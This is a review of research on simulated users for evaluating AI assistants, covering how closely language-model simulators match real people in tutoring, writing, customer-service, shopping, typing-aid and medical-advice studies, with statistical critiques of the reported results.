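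Earlier simulators exchanged coded acts instead of free text. The first statistical ones predicted the user's next act from the system's last act alone, so nothing kept the user's requests consistent. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) gave the simulated user a hidden goal and an agenda, a stack of things the user still has to say. If the goal is a bar that serves beer and the system offers a wine bar, the correction goes on top of the stack and the user says it next. A tourist information system trained with this simulator found a suitable venue in 145 of 160 dialogues with 40 people. The trial tested no other system, so it couldn't show whether the simulator ranked systems correctly.

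### SimulatorArena

The 107 participants in *SimulatorArena* held 909 conversations with nine assistants. In 450 of them, the participant chose a difficult math problem and the assistant acted as tutor. In the other 459, the assistant helped write an email or letter, a blog post or a creative piece. Participants then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user with the same assistants and rate the results, which cost less than 3% as much.

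The simulated students were polite and explained all their reasoning when the user model had only a task description and an instruction to think before writing. They averaged 90 words per message, while real students averaged 16. The researchers therefore gave the user model a profile of the person it was replacing, which GPT-4o extracted from that person's real conversation. One part of the profile covers knowledge and preferences. For tutoring, it lists the concepts the problem requires and grades the person's grasp of each on four levels. For writing, it records preferences such as tone.

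The other part of the profile covers style. GPT-4o compared ten real conversations with simulated versions and listed the differences. The final list for tutoring has 12 attributes of writing, such as spelling, and 17 of interaction, such as how often the person asks for clarification. Some versions also specify a range of message lengths, again taken from the real conversation.

The table shows the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings. The middle row uses three groups of conversations per assistant, split by problem difficulty or document type, for a total of 27 groups per task.

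| | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, best profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The main result is the rise from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. With 27 data points, a rough 95% interval for the 0.77 is

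$$\tanh\!\Big(\operatorname{artanh}(0.77)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{27-3}}\Big)=\tanh(1.02\pm0.40)$$

which runs from 0.55 to 0.89. This assumes that the 27 groups are independent, but they come from only nine assistants, and a good tutor is likely to do well at all three levels of difficulty. If the three groups for each assistant carried no more information than one, the interval would run from 0.22 to 0.95.

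The improvement over the version without a profile is statistically significant, but the test also treats the groups as independent, and the researchers picked the best of eight profile versions for each task. In tutoring, the best profile described only interaction style, while the full profile scored only 0.65. In writing, the full profile was best at 0.71, but specifying message length alone did equally well. A developer with a different kind of task wouldn't know which version to use.

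The bottom row matters most to someone choosing an assistant. In tutoring, the simulated user ranked the nine assistants very well, even without a profile. In writing, it ranked them poorly, but seven of the nine had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so their true order is uncertain. It still identified the two weak assistants. Individual ratings are hard to predict because people disagree. When two participants used the same assistant for the same writing topic, their ratings differed by more than one point 42% of the time.

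Part of the remaining error comes from the rater. When GPT-4o rated the real tutoring conversations, its ratings correlated at 0.83 with the participants' own over the same 27 groups. A perfect imitation of the students would therefore probably have improved the 0.77 correlation only slightly.

### Can a profile represent a new user?

*SimulatorArena* draws each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulation is meant to reproduce, so the profile may reflect the assistant as well as the person. For example, a student with a confusing tutor may write short, frustrated messages, and the profile will describe a terse, frustrated student. When this simulated student meets the same tutor, the rater may give a low score partly because of the student's tone.

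A new user has no conversation to extract a profile from. The researchers later tested 18 assistants, including newer ones, with a fixed set of the old profiles. This gives every assistant the same simulated users, but the correlations above don't show how well this method predicts what people would think of the new assistants. A fairer test would take a profile from one conversation and predict the same person's rating of a different assistant. Participants averaged more than eight conversations each, so the existing data may be enough to run this test.

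*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addressed part of the problem with 7,275 profiles built from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as using "hmm" when hesitating, with examples from the person's messages that show how far to take the habit. A language model then judged whether simulated and real conversations matched in five respects. Profiles raised the overall match rate from 24% to 45%. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without a profile, while the average for the other four respects rose from 7% to 33%.

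Before each test, Zhu and colleagues deleted any examples that came from the test conversation, but they kept the commands. In 150 of the 600 tests, the person had only one conversation, so every command was based on the conversation the simulation was supposed to match. In another 380, some of the profile came from the test conversation. Only the remaining 70 used profiles built entirely from other conversations.

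The profiles do have an advantage over invented personalities. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 wrote stage directions such as sobbing, while GPT-4o only wrote that it was really upset. A test's difficulty can therefore depend on which model plays the user. Real profiles didn't remove this dependence. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, they lowered the agent's success rate by about three points on average, but the change ranged from a loss of 15.5 points to a gain of 7.3, depending on the user model and the type of task.

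### Training a model on users' messages

A model trained to be a helpful assistant tends to keep acting like one when asked to play a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b to write the user's messages instead, using 343,951 WildChat conversations. Given the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted, the model learned to predict the user's next message. It also learned to produce a marker ending the conversation after the assistant's last reply.

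The summary is deliberately vague. In early experiments, a model given all the details repeated them, and a model given no summary couldn't be directed to a particular task. Training also worked better starting from a model that had only learned to predict text than from one already trained as an assistant.

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8b with GPT-4o, which they had prompted to play a user.

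| | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the task summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Probability of human authorship, according to an AI detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (100 is perfect) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests another | 71% | 95% | – |

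To test whether the models stayed in role, the researchers had the user ask a multiple-choice question and the assistant reply that it didn't know. GPT-4o, playing the user, then answered the question itself 61% of the time.

The choice of user model also changed the assistant's score. On 65 math and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt these tasks, so it isn't clear which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real users. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the task information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also added its own requirements much more often, such as a particular function name. An assistant can fail because it never received a requirement, or possibly because it followed one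 that the automatic check didn't expect. Real users cause both problems too, so a realistic score requires a user model that causes them about as often as people do.

### Reacting to a bad assistant

A user model that matches recorded conversations may still behave unrealistically with a new assistant. To test this, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (*ConvApparel*, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with one of two assistants. One was helpful, while the other misinterpreted requests, digressed and used a degraded search engine. After each conversation, participants recorded how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn.

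The researchers built three simulated shoppers. The first had only written instructions, the second also received three similar real conversations as examples at every turn, and the third was a model fine-tuned on the recordings. In a shorter account also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe the first as unnaturally polite and patient. Even when the second and third had seen only conversations with the helpful assistant, they reacted to the bad one much as people did, with more frustration and fewer accepted recommendations. This is encouraging evidence for training on real conversations, though it involves only one kind of bad assistant.

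None of the three could pass for human. A classifier trained to distinguish real from simulated conversations gave the simulated ones an average 0.4% probability of being real. But a simple classifier that used only single words and word pairs was 92% accurate, so the differences may be largely in vocabulary, which may not affect which assistant does better.

A language model's estimates of participants' satisfaction had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the participants' own ratings. Human raters who read the same conversations did no better (0.16), although they agreed fairly well with the model (0.58). Agreement between a language model and human raters is therefore weak evidence that either one's estimates match how the user felt.

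### Information the assistant has to earn

Another way to make a user model less cooperative is to control when it reveals information. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the user model reveals a hidden detail only when the assistant asks about it. For example, asking how much the user wants to spend reveals only the budget. This rewards relevant questions, but an assistant can still succeed by asking about everything.

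In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter rule for testing assistants that offer emotional support. The user model has a list of possible disclosures, divided into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. A trust level from 0 to 4 determines which ones it may reveal. For example, the simulated person may have lost a job, feel ashamed and fear being a burden. At levels 0 and 1, they may mention only the job. If the assistant accurately describes how they feel, trust rises to 2 and they may admit the shame. Trust rises to 3 if the assistant keeps this up for at least two exchanges, and to 4 if it then responds to the shame without avoiding the subject or lecturing. At level 4, they may reveal the fear.

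A lecture lowers trust by one level and makes the person guarded about the subject. A bland reply lowers trust from any higher level to 1. At level 4, a bland reply therefore lowers trust by three levels and a lecture by only one, which seems unlikely to be true of people.

The rule affects which assistants look best. When Liu and colleagues removed the details of the rule from the user model's training data, at least one of 12 assistants moved three places in the ranking, compared with one place when they repeated the original test. Using a general-purpose model prompted to follow the rule barely changed the ranking but raised every score by about half a point. But both tests compared the results with those from an earlier version of the same simulated user, so we can't tell from these results which ranking people would agree with.

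Evidence from people only partly supports the rule. In 999 real conversations, people more often revealed deep material after the assistant had met one of the conditions for trust. But how far trust had risen didn't reliably predict how much they eventually revealed. Liu and colleagues note that people can be less inhibited with an AI than the rule assumes. In a separate test, five members of the project team saw part of a real conversation, followed by the real next message and a simulated one. They mistook the simulated message for the real one 38% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference.

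### Measuring the distance from real users

A simulator can play a convincing user in each conversation and still misrepresent users as a group, for instance if every user it plays is patient. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated users as groups in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a fixed assistant.

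For each conversation, a language model described the user's behavior in six respects, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. A second model converted each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers. A clustering program then sorted the real and simulated users into 500 groups. If $P(c)$ is the share of real users in group $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

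$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac12\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\frac12\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the share of users in each group is the same for real and simulated users. If there were only two groups, terse and talkative, and 60% of real users but 10% of simulated ones were terse, the divergence would be 0.15 with natural logarithms. The forward and backward Kullback–Leibler divergences help distinguish real users' behavior that the simulator fails to reproduce from simulated behavior that real users don't show.

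The researchers also compared real users with other real users who had similar goals, to find out how large the divergence would be for a perfect simulator. The table shows some of the results.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
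| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

All 24 simulators were much further from real users than real users were from one another. UserLM-8b was the closest for writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Larger models weren't consistently better. Mixing two simulators helped only when they behaved differently from each other.

The groups seem meaningful. When 15 people saw three descriptions, two from the same group, they picked the odd one out 87% of the time. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected solutions and asked for alternatives about as often as people did. It was seldom as terse or commanding, and it added greetings and enthusiastic thanks that people rarely used.

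A single distance doesn't distinguish differences that affect an assistant's success from those that don't. A simulated user who gives extra thanks is probably harmless, but one who volunteers every detail makes the task easier. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) measures how much of the information users supply. A language model identifies the key pieces of information in each conversation and records whether the user or the assistant supplied them. The paper then compares the odds, $u/(1-u)$, for simulated and real users, where $u$ is the user's share. If real users supplied 40% of the information and simulated ones 60%, the odds would be 0.67 and 1.5, so the simulated users would be doing some of the assistant's work. The paper also compares how simulated and real users' feedback changes after the assistant makes a mistake.

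## Customer-service and shopping agents with simulated and real customers

A customer-service agent has to find out what the customer wants and then change something in the company's records. A program can check those records afterward, so nobody has to judge whether the agent did its job. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test built on this principle, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent is a language model with a policy document and tools for tasks such as looking up an order or exchanging items. Another language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees.

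In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The shop's rules don't allow both, so the correct outcome is to return the bottle and change nothing else. The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}$$

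where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise they are 0. An agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but can still earn the full reward, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

This check works only if each instruction has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 agent and looked for ambiguities in the tasks it often failed. This removed wording that confused a simulated customer, but real people may misread other wording.

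### People in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues gave the customer's instructions to 451 people, who talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2. They collected 495 human conversations, three for each of the 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models playing customers, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%. That 14.2-point gap is too large to be explained by the human figure's margin of error, which is about 4 points, but it is the largest of 31 gaps.

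The agent did worse with the four models fine-tuned to imitate people, including UserLM-8b, than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. *UserProxyBench* (2026) treats following instructions as separate from being humanlike, because a simulated customer who invents facts or stops early changes the task, however human they sound. An agent could also have the same success rate with a simulator as with people by accident, if the simulator's excessive helpfulness raised the rate as much as its mistakes lowered it.

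The customers simulated by GPT-4o were wordier and more polite than the real ones. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They used polite expressions in 15% of messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one participant typed only those. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the participant needed eight.

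The human results may be too favorable. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey responsibly. This screening is reasonable with paid participants, but it removes careless and confused customers, whom a real company would have to serve.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four scores cover behavior: style, how much information the customer gives, how they handle questions, and how they react to errors. Each is an average over several habits. If a habit has frequency $M$ in simulation and $H$ among people, its score is

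$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores $100\times 2\times15.3/(49.0+15.3)=48$, and its use of short messages scores 7. The remaining two scores measure how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, has an index of 76.0, while people compared with other people reach 92.7. Newer models aren't reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 61.7, lower than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

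The success-rate score uses a calibration error. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and average the gaps between simulation and people:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|p_{\text{sim}}(b)-p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and the two $p$ terms are the agent's success rates. Comparing people with other people gives an error of 0.081, about what chance would produce with 165 conversations on each side. GPT-4o's error is 0.096, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is 0.081, the same as the human one. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall index is 60.3, the second lowest of the 27 general-purpose models. With so many models, its match with people's success rates may be partly luck. Still, a developer who only wants to estimate a success rate shouldn't choose a simulator by its overall index.

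Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the behavior with a better prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The table shows the results on 50 tasks.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
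| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite but far too uncertain. The simulator also expressed emotion less often, even though the prompt included an instruction to express more. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work.

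*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) had more success with an automated search. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates customer personas, such as a distracted commuter, and the search favored versions whose conversations resembled those of Zhou and colleagues' participants. On the shop tasks, the average of the four behavior scores rose from 35 to 77, compared with 88 for people. Some of this gain was guaranteed because the search optimized closely related measurements. More convincing evidence came from a blind test, in which 16 annotators judged the new simulated customers to be human 80% of the time, the same rate as for real people, compared with 47% for the standard simulator.

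### Whose judgment counts as success

Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study rated the agent after each conversation, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's ratings of how humanlike the agent was by 55% of the scale, and their ratings of the agent's overall performance by 18%. The model was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

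People's judgments also differed from the database check. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check therefore barely predicts whether the customer thought the task had succeeded. One reason is that an agent can earn the full reward by correctly refusing a request that the policy forbids, which leaves the customer without what they wanted. Another is that customers can't see the database, so they may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card.

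When customers are satisfied with a conversation that failed the check, the check may still be right. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people read 150 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which language models played the customers. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that the readers rated as satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate for all 150, so the readers' satisfaction gave no information about success. The readers were not the customers, but they could see everything the agent had told the customers. A company has to measure both customer satisfaction and whether the records are correct, and a simulated customer that predicts one may be useless for predicting the other.

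### Are the hardest tasks easier with people?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model playing the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could report a 9-point improvement without changing the agent. Seshadri and colleagues note that the benchmark may have been in the newer model's training data, which could account for some of the difference.

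To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues first ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each level of success from zero to five successful runs. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in every simulated run, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. The researchers conclude that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

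Some of this would have happened even if the simulated customers had behaved exactly like people. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row with probability $0.8^5$, or about one third. The group with no successes will therefore include some tasks that failed every time by chance, and their success rates will rise on new runs, an effect called regression to the mean. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to select the tasks and to calculate their simulated success rates, and they didn't correct for this effect.

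A rough calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose that, before the runs, every true success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. A task that succeeds in $k$ of $n$ runs then has an expected true rate of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

For tasks with no successes in five runs, this gives 14%, so regression to the mean explains nearly half of the rise from 0% to 30.8%. For tasks with three successes, it gives 57%, still far above 39.0%. And because the 115 shop tasks averaged 67.8% success in simulation, tasks in the 60% group should, if anything, have done slightly better on a second try. The selection therefore does not explain the overestimate on moderately difficult tasks, but that overestimate comes from only three tasks, and one confusing instruction could have caused much of it.

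The overall calibration error for the American participants was 15.1 percentage points. On the same assumption, regression alone would produce about 9 points, even with a perfect simulator. Zhou and colleagues' version of the measure is less vulnerable to this effect because they grouped tasks by their average success with all 31 simulators.

The same problem affects another of Seshadri and colleagues' findings. When they told the simulated customer to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of success. They take this as evidence that task difficulty depends on the prompt. But if all true success rates were equally likely, we would expect about 11 tasks to move even if the runs were repeated with the original prompt.

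### Differences between groups of customers

In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Regression to the mean can't explain differences between groups, since they all drew from the same 18 tasks. The US difference was significant ($p<0.001$) after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, whose rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the study had only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group. Younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43% and 47%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

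Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the average success rate in simulation was exactly 50%. This was close to the average for real speakers of Standard American English but 11 points too high for the other American group. No single simulated customer could have matched both groups. The groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap comes from language.

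Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those in simulation. But the people were acting out written instructions, so they could forget or misread details that real customers would know about their own orders. Some of the difference between simulated and human results may therefore come from role-playing. Zhou and colleagues' study has the same weakness.

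### Choosing between agents

Both τ-bench studies tested only one agent when they compared simulated users with people. They show that simulation gives the wrong level of success, but they can't show whether it ranks agents incorrectly. *SimulatorArena* compared several assistants and found that simulated and real users agreed well on their ranking in tutoring but not in writing.

Bodhwani and colleagues tested 25 versions of customer-service agents. A language-model judge's ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.94 with the database check's ranking, or 0.93 when a different model played the customer. However, when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. All the customers were simulated, so the results show that the ranking is stable in simulation but don't show whether it would hold with real people.

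*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* includes a small live test of two agents, one trained on conversations with the standard simulated customer and the other on a mixture that included the new personas. The agent trained on the mixture did better with difficult simulated customers, such as impatient or confused ones. It also did better with real people, succeeding in 36.4% of its chats, compared with 29.5% for the other agent. There were 239 live chats with 36 people, and if each agent had about half of them, the margin of error on that 7-point difference is about 12 points. A comparison within tasks favored the agent trained on the mixture more strongly, with twice the odds of success. A language model suggested what participants might say next and how they might behave, so the live test wasn't entirely independent of simulation.

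### Shopping with a digital twin

A simulated customer can also represent a particular person. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, asked 40 people to shop with Rufus, Amazon's chat assistant. Each person had two tasks, such as finding a waterproof hiking jacket for under $200. The researchers then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to create a "digital twin" of each participant, based on their personality, habits and shopping behavior, and gave it the same tasks.

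The twins' decisions on whether to buy something matched people's with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. However, all the participants bought something, so a program that always made a purchase would have scored 1. The twins and people each exchanged about two messages with Rufus per session. The twins explored more, clicking on 1.9 recommended products per session, compared with 1.2 for people.

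The twins chose the same product as their human counterparts in one of 80 sessions (1.3%). Two people given the same task would also seldom choose the same product. About 23% of the participants' choices were duplicates, which implies that any two people would match between 1% and 5% of the time if around 20 people did each task. The twins therefore predicted a person's choice no better than another shopper's choice would have, even though their profiles drew partly on that person's behavior in the study.

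People were more satisfied with their purchases than the twins were, averaging 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.97. But the twins' written comments were more uniformly positive. Human participants complained that Rufus had assumed the wrong gender or showed too few products at once, while the twins mostly praised its efficiency. A company that relied on the twins' comments would probably have missed both complaints. The paper contradicts itself on whether people or twins more strongly preferred Rufus to ordinary search. It also tested only one assistant, so it can't show whether the twins would have chosen the same assistant as their human counterparts.

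## Cases in which people overturned the simulated result

On τ-bench, the agent's success rate differed between simulated and real customers. The gap has been larger for typing aids, medical chatbots and artificial hands, where programs did very well in testing and then helped people much less than expected, or even slowed them down.

Some of these disagreements reverse a ranking or the sign of an effect, but more often a benefit only shrinks. The test that people contradicted may not have involved a simulated person, because many developers use static tests, in which they feed recorded or written inputs to a program and check the output without any real or simulated person reacting to it.

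### Typing aids and the time it takes to read

Word prediction lists a few guesses at the word someone is typing, so that one keystroke can replace several. Developers can test it without a typist by running the program over a text and counting the keystrokes that a perfect user would save.

Suppose a message takes 100 keystrokes at 0.25 seconds each, or 25 seconds. If word prediction saves 40 keystrokes, the other 60 take 15 seconds. But if the typist also spends 0.3 seconds reading the list of predictions after each of those 60 keystrokes, the reading adds 18 seconds and the message takes 33 seconds.

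Let $k$ be the time per keystroke, $s$ the share of keystrokes saved and $r$ the reading time after each remaining keystroke. The typist breaks even when

$$(1-s)(k+r)=k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{s}{1-s}\,k$$

In the example, this is 0.17 seconds, which is very little time to read a list of words. Reading the list only after every second keystroke would reduce the total to 24 seconds, provided the typist missed no useful suggestions. Slow typists can read for longer. Someone who needs 1.5 seconds per key, perhaps because they type with a stick attached to their head, could read for a full second each time before losing any time.

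A simulated typist can include this reading time. In *Modeling of User Performance with Computer Access and Alternative Communication Systems*, Horstmann and Levine (1989) simulated someone who can press only one or two switches. The computer highlights rows of letters in turn, and the user presses a switch at the right row and again at the right letter. The simulated user takes 0.1 seconds for each small mental step, plus the time for actions such as searching a list. It typed 3.58 words per minute letter by letter, and 3.16 and 2.92 with two word-prediction systems. The slower of these systems would have reached only 3.01 even if every word in its dictionary had appeared on the first list.

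Koester and Levine (1994), in *Learning and performance of able-bodied individuals using scanning systems*, later had two groups of people without disabilities copy text with this kind of row-and-column system. The systems differed only in whether they offered word prediction, which did not significantly increase speed. The earlier simulation had correctly predicted no benefit, whereas an estimate based on saved keystrokes would have predicted one.

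*Validation of a keystroke-level model for a text entry system* (Levine and Koester, 1994) used a simulated typist to predict how much word prediction would speed up people with and without spinal cord injuries, then compared the predictions with the participants' actual performance. When the model's parameters were set independently of that performance, the predicted improvement was wrong by 11 percentage points for people without injuries and by 53 points for people with them. With parameters taken from the participants' own data, the average error fell to 6 points. The model's basic structure was therefore sound, but making it accurate required data from the trial it was supposed to replace.

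*Word Prediction and Communication Rate in AAC*, by Trnka, McCaw and colleagues, probably describes the same trial. (AAC, augmentative and alternative communication, includes devices that speak for people who can't.) Participants pressed keys with a head stick or a hand splint. Word prediction made those without injuries moderately faster and those with spinal cord injuries drastically slower. The injured participants were already experts at typing letter by letter, and word prediction slowed them to the speed of the novices. If the simulated typist had predicted any gain for them, as seems likely, the trial reversed the simulated result. But the researchers had told participants when to read the list of predicted words, and people free to ignore it might have lost less speed.

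Results from other trials vary just as widely. *Influence of word prediction settings* (2015) reports that word prediction slowed people by up to 71% in some studies and sped them up by up to 45% in others.

### When better predictions helped

Trnka and colleagues suspected that poor predictions were part of the trouble. They had 28 adults without motor impairments copy transcripts of telephone conversations on an on-screen keyboard. After each key press, the keyboard ignored further presses for 1.5 seconds, which limited participants to about 8 words per minute, a typical speed for people who use such devices. The list of predictions changed only after the delay, so participants couldn't read the new predictions while they waited.

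Each participant typed on three different days, once without word prediction, once with a basic program and once with an advanced one. The basic program suggested recently used words and filled the rest of its five-word list alphabetically from a dictionary. The advanced program also based its suggestions on the two preceding words. Participants decided when to look at the list.

| | No prediction | Basic | Advanced |
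|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per keystroke | 2.26 | 2.59 | 2.95 |
| Keystrokes a perfect user would save | – | 25.5% | 55.6% |
| Keystrokes people saved | – | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Words per minute | 5.15 | 5.62 | 8.17 |

People typed 59% faster with the advanced program than without prediction, and 9% faster with the basic one. The formula above reproduces both results almost exactly. For example, people using the advanced program made 47.9% as many keystrokes as they did without prediction, but took 2.95 seconds per keystroke instead of 2.26, which works out to a 60% gain in speed.

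A static test that assumed a perfect user with no reading time would have predicted that users would be 125% faster with the advanced program and 34% faster with the basic one. Real users gained much less, but the test would have been right that both programs helped and that the advanced one was better.

The better program also added more time to each keystroke, 0.69 seconds compared with 0.33 for the basic one. A simulated typist with one fixed reading time would not show this difference. People probably read the better program's list more often, since they took 94% of the possible savings with it, compared with 78% with the basic one.

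If a faster typist also needed 0.69 extra seconds per keystroke and saved the same share of keystrokes, the advanced program would slow them down if their normal time per key was below about 0.63 seconds. The program had also learned from other conversations in the collection that supplied the test texts, so it may have predicted those texts better than it would predict someone's own messages.

Evidence from other typists fits this pattern. Pouplin, Roche and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of word prediction settings (frequency of use)*, tested 45 people with spinal cord injuries in the neck. Predictions that adapted to the words each person used sped up typing for those with the highest injuries, who generally have the least use of their arms and hands. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had people write captions for images and found that suggestions increased typing speed, but less so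 for faster typists. The suggestions also made captions shorter, with fewer words that the program hadn't predicted, an effect that can't appear when a simulated typist copies a fixed sentence.

*A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (Quinn and Zhai, 2016) tested a phone keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when their probability passed a threshold. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) cites this experiment among several showing that suggestions save keystrokes and that people often find them helpful, but that they also demand attention. A developer who counted keystrokes and surveyed users could therefore find that a keyboard saves keystrokes and that users like it, even if it saves no time. The 2026 paper presents a simulated typist that weighs the effort of reading suggestions, since phone users already divide their attention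 between the keys and the text.

### Medical advice from chatbots

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone identified the correct medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

The result differed by at least 60 percentage points from the baseline, which was a static test. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* attributes such gaps partly to what happens before the model can start on the medical problem. People may have vague concerns, play down a symptom, or misunderstand which symptom matters. Someone has to turn such a concern into a description a clinician could use, whereas a written scenario already provides one.

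The drop is large, but whether the models helped depends on how often people identify the condition without one. A rate of 34% with a model would mean the model was useful if people managed 20% on their own, but harmful if they managed 40%.

A smaller trial did find a large benefit over working without a model, but its participants were medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students, half of whom used a language model, diagnosed cases of diseases such as lupus. Those with the model gave the correct diagnosis as their first choice 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, of a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model were right, compared with none of those without it.

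The students probably knew which findings to give the model and could recognize a plausible answer. The cases, models and working methods also differed from those in Bean and colleagues' trial, so training may explain only some of the gap between 34.5% and 77.5%. But the result shows that a model's medical knowledge isn't always lost when a person uses the model to solve a problem.

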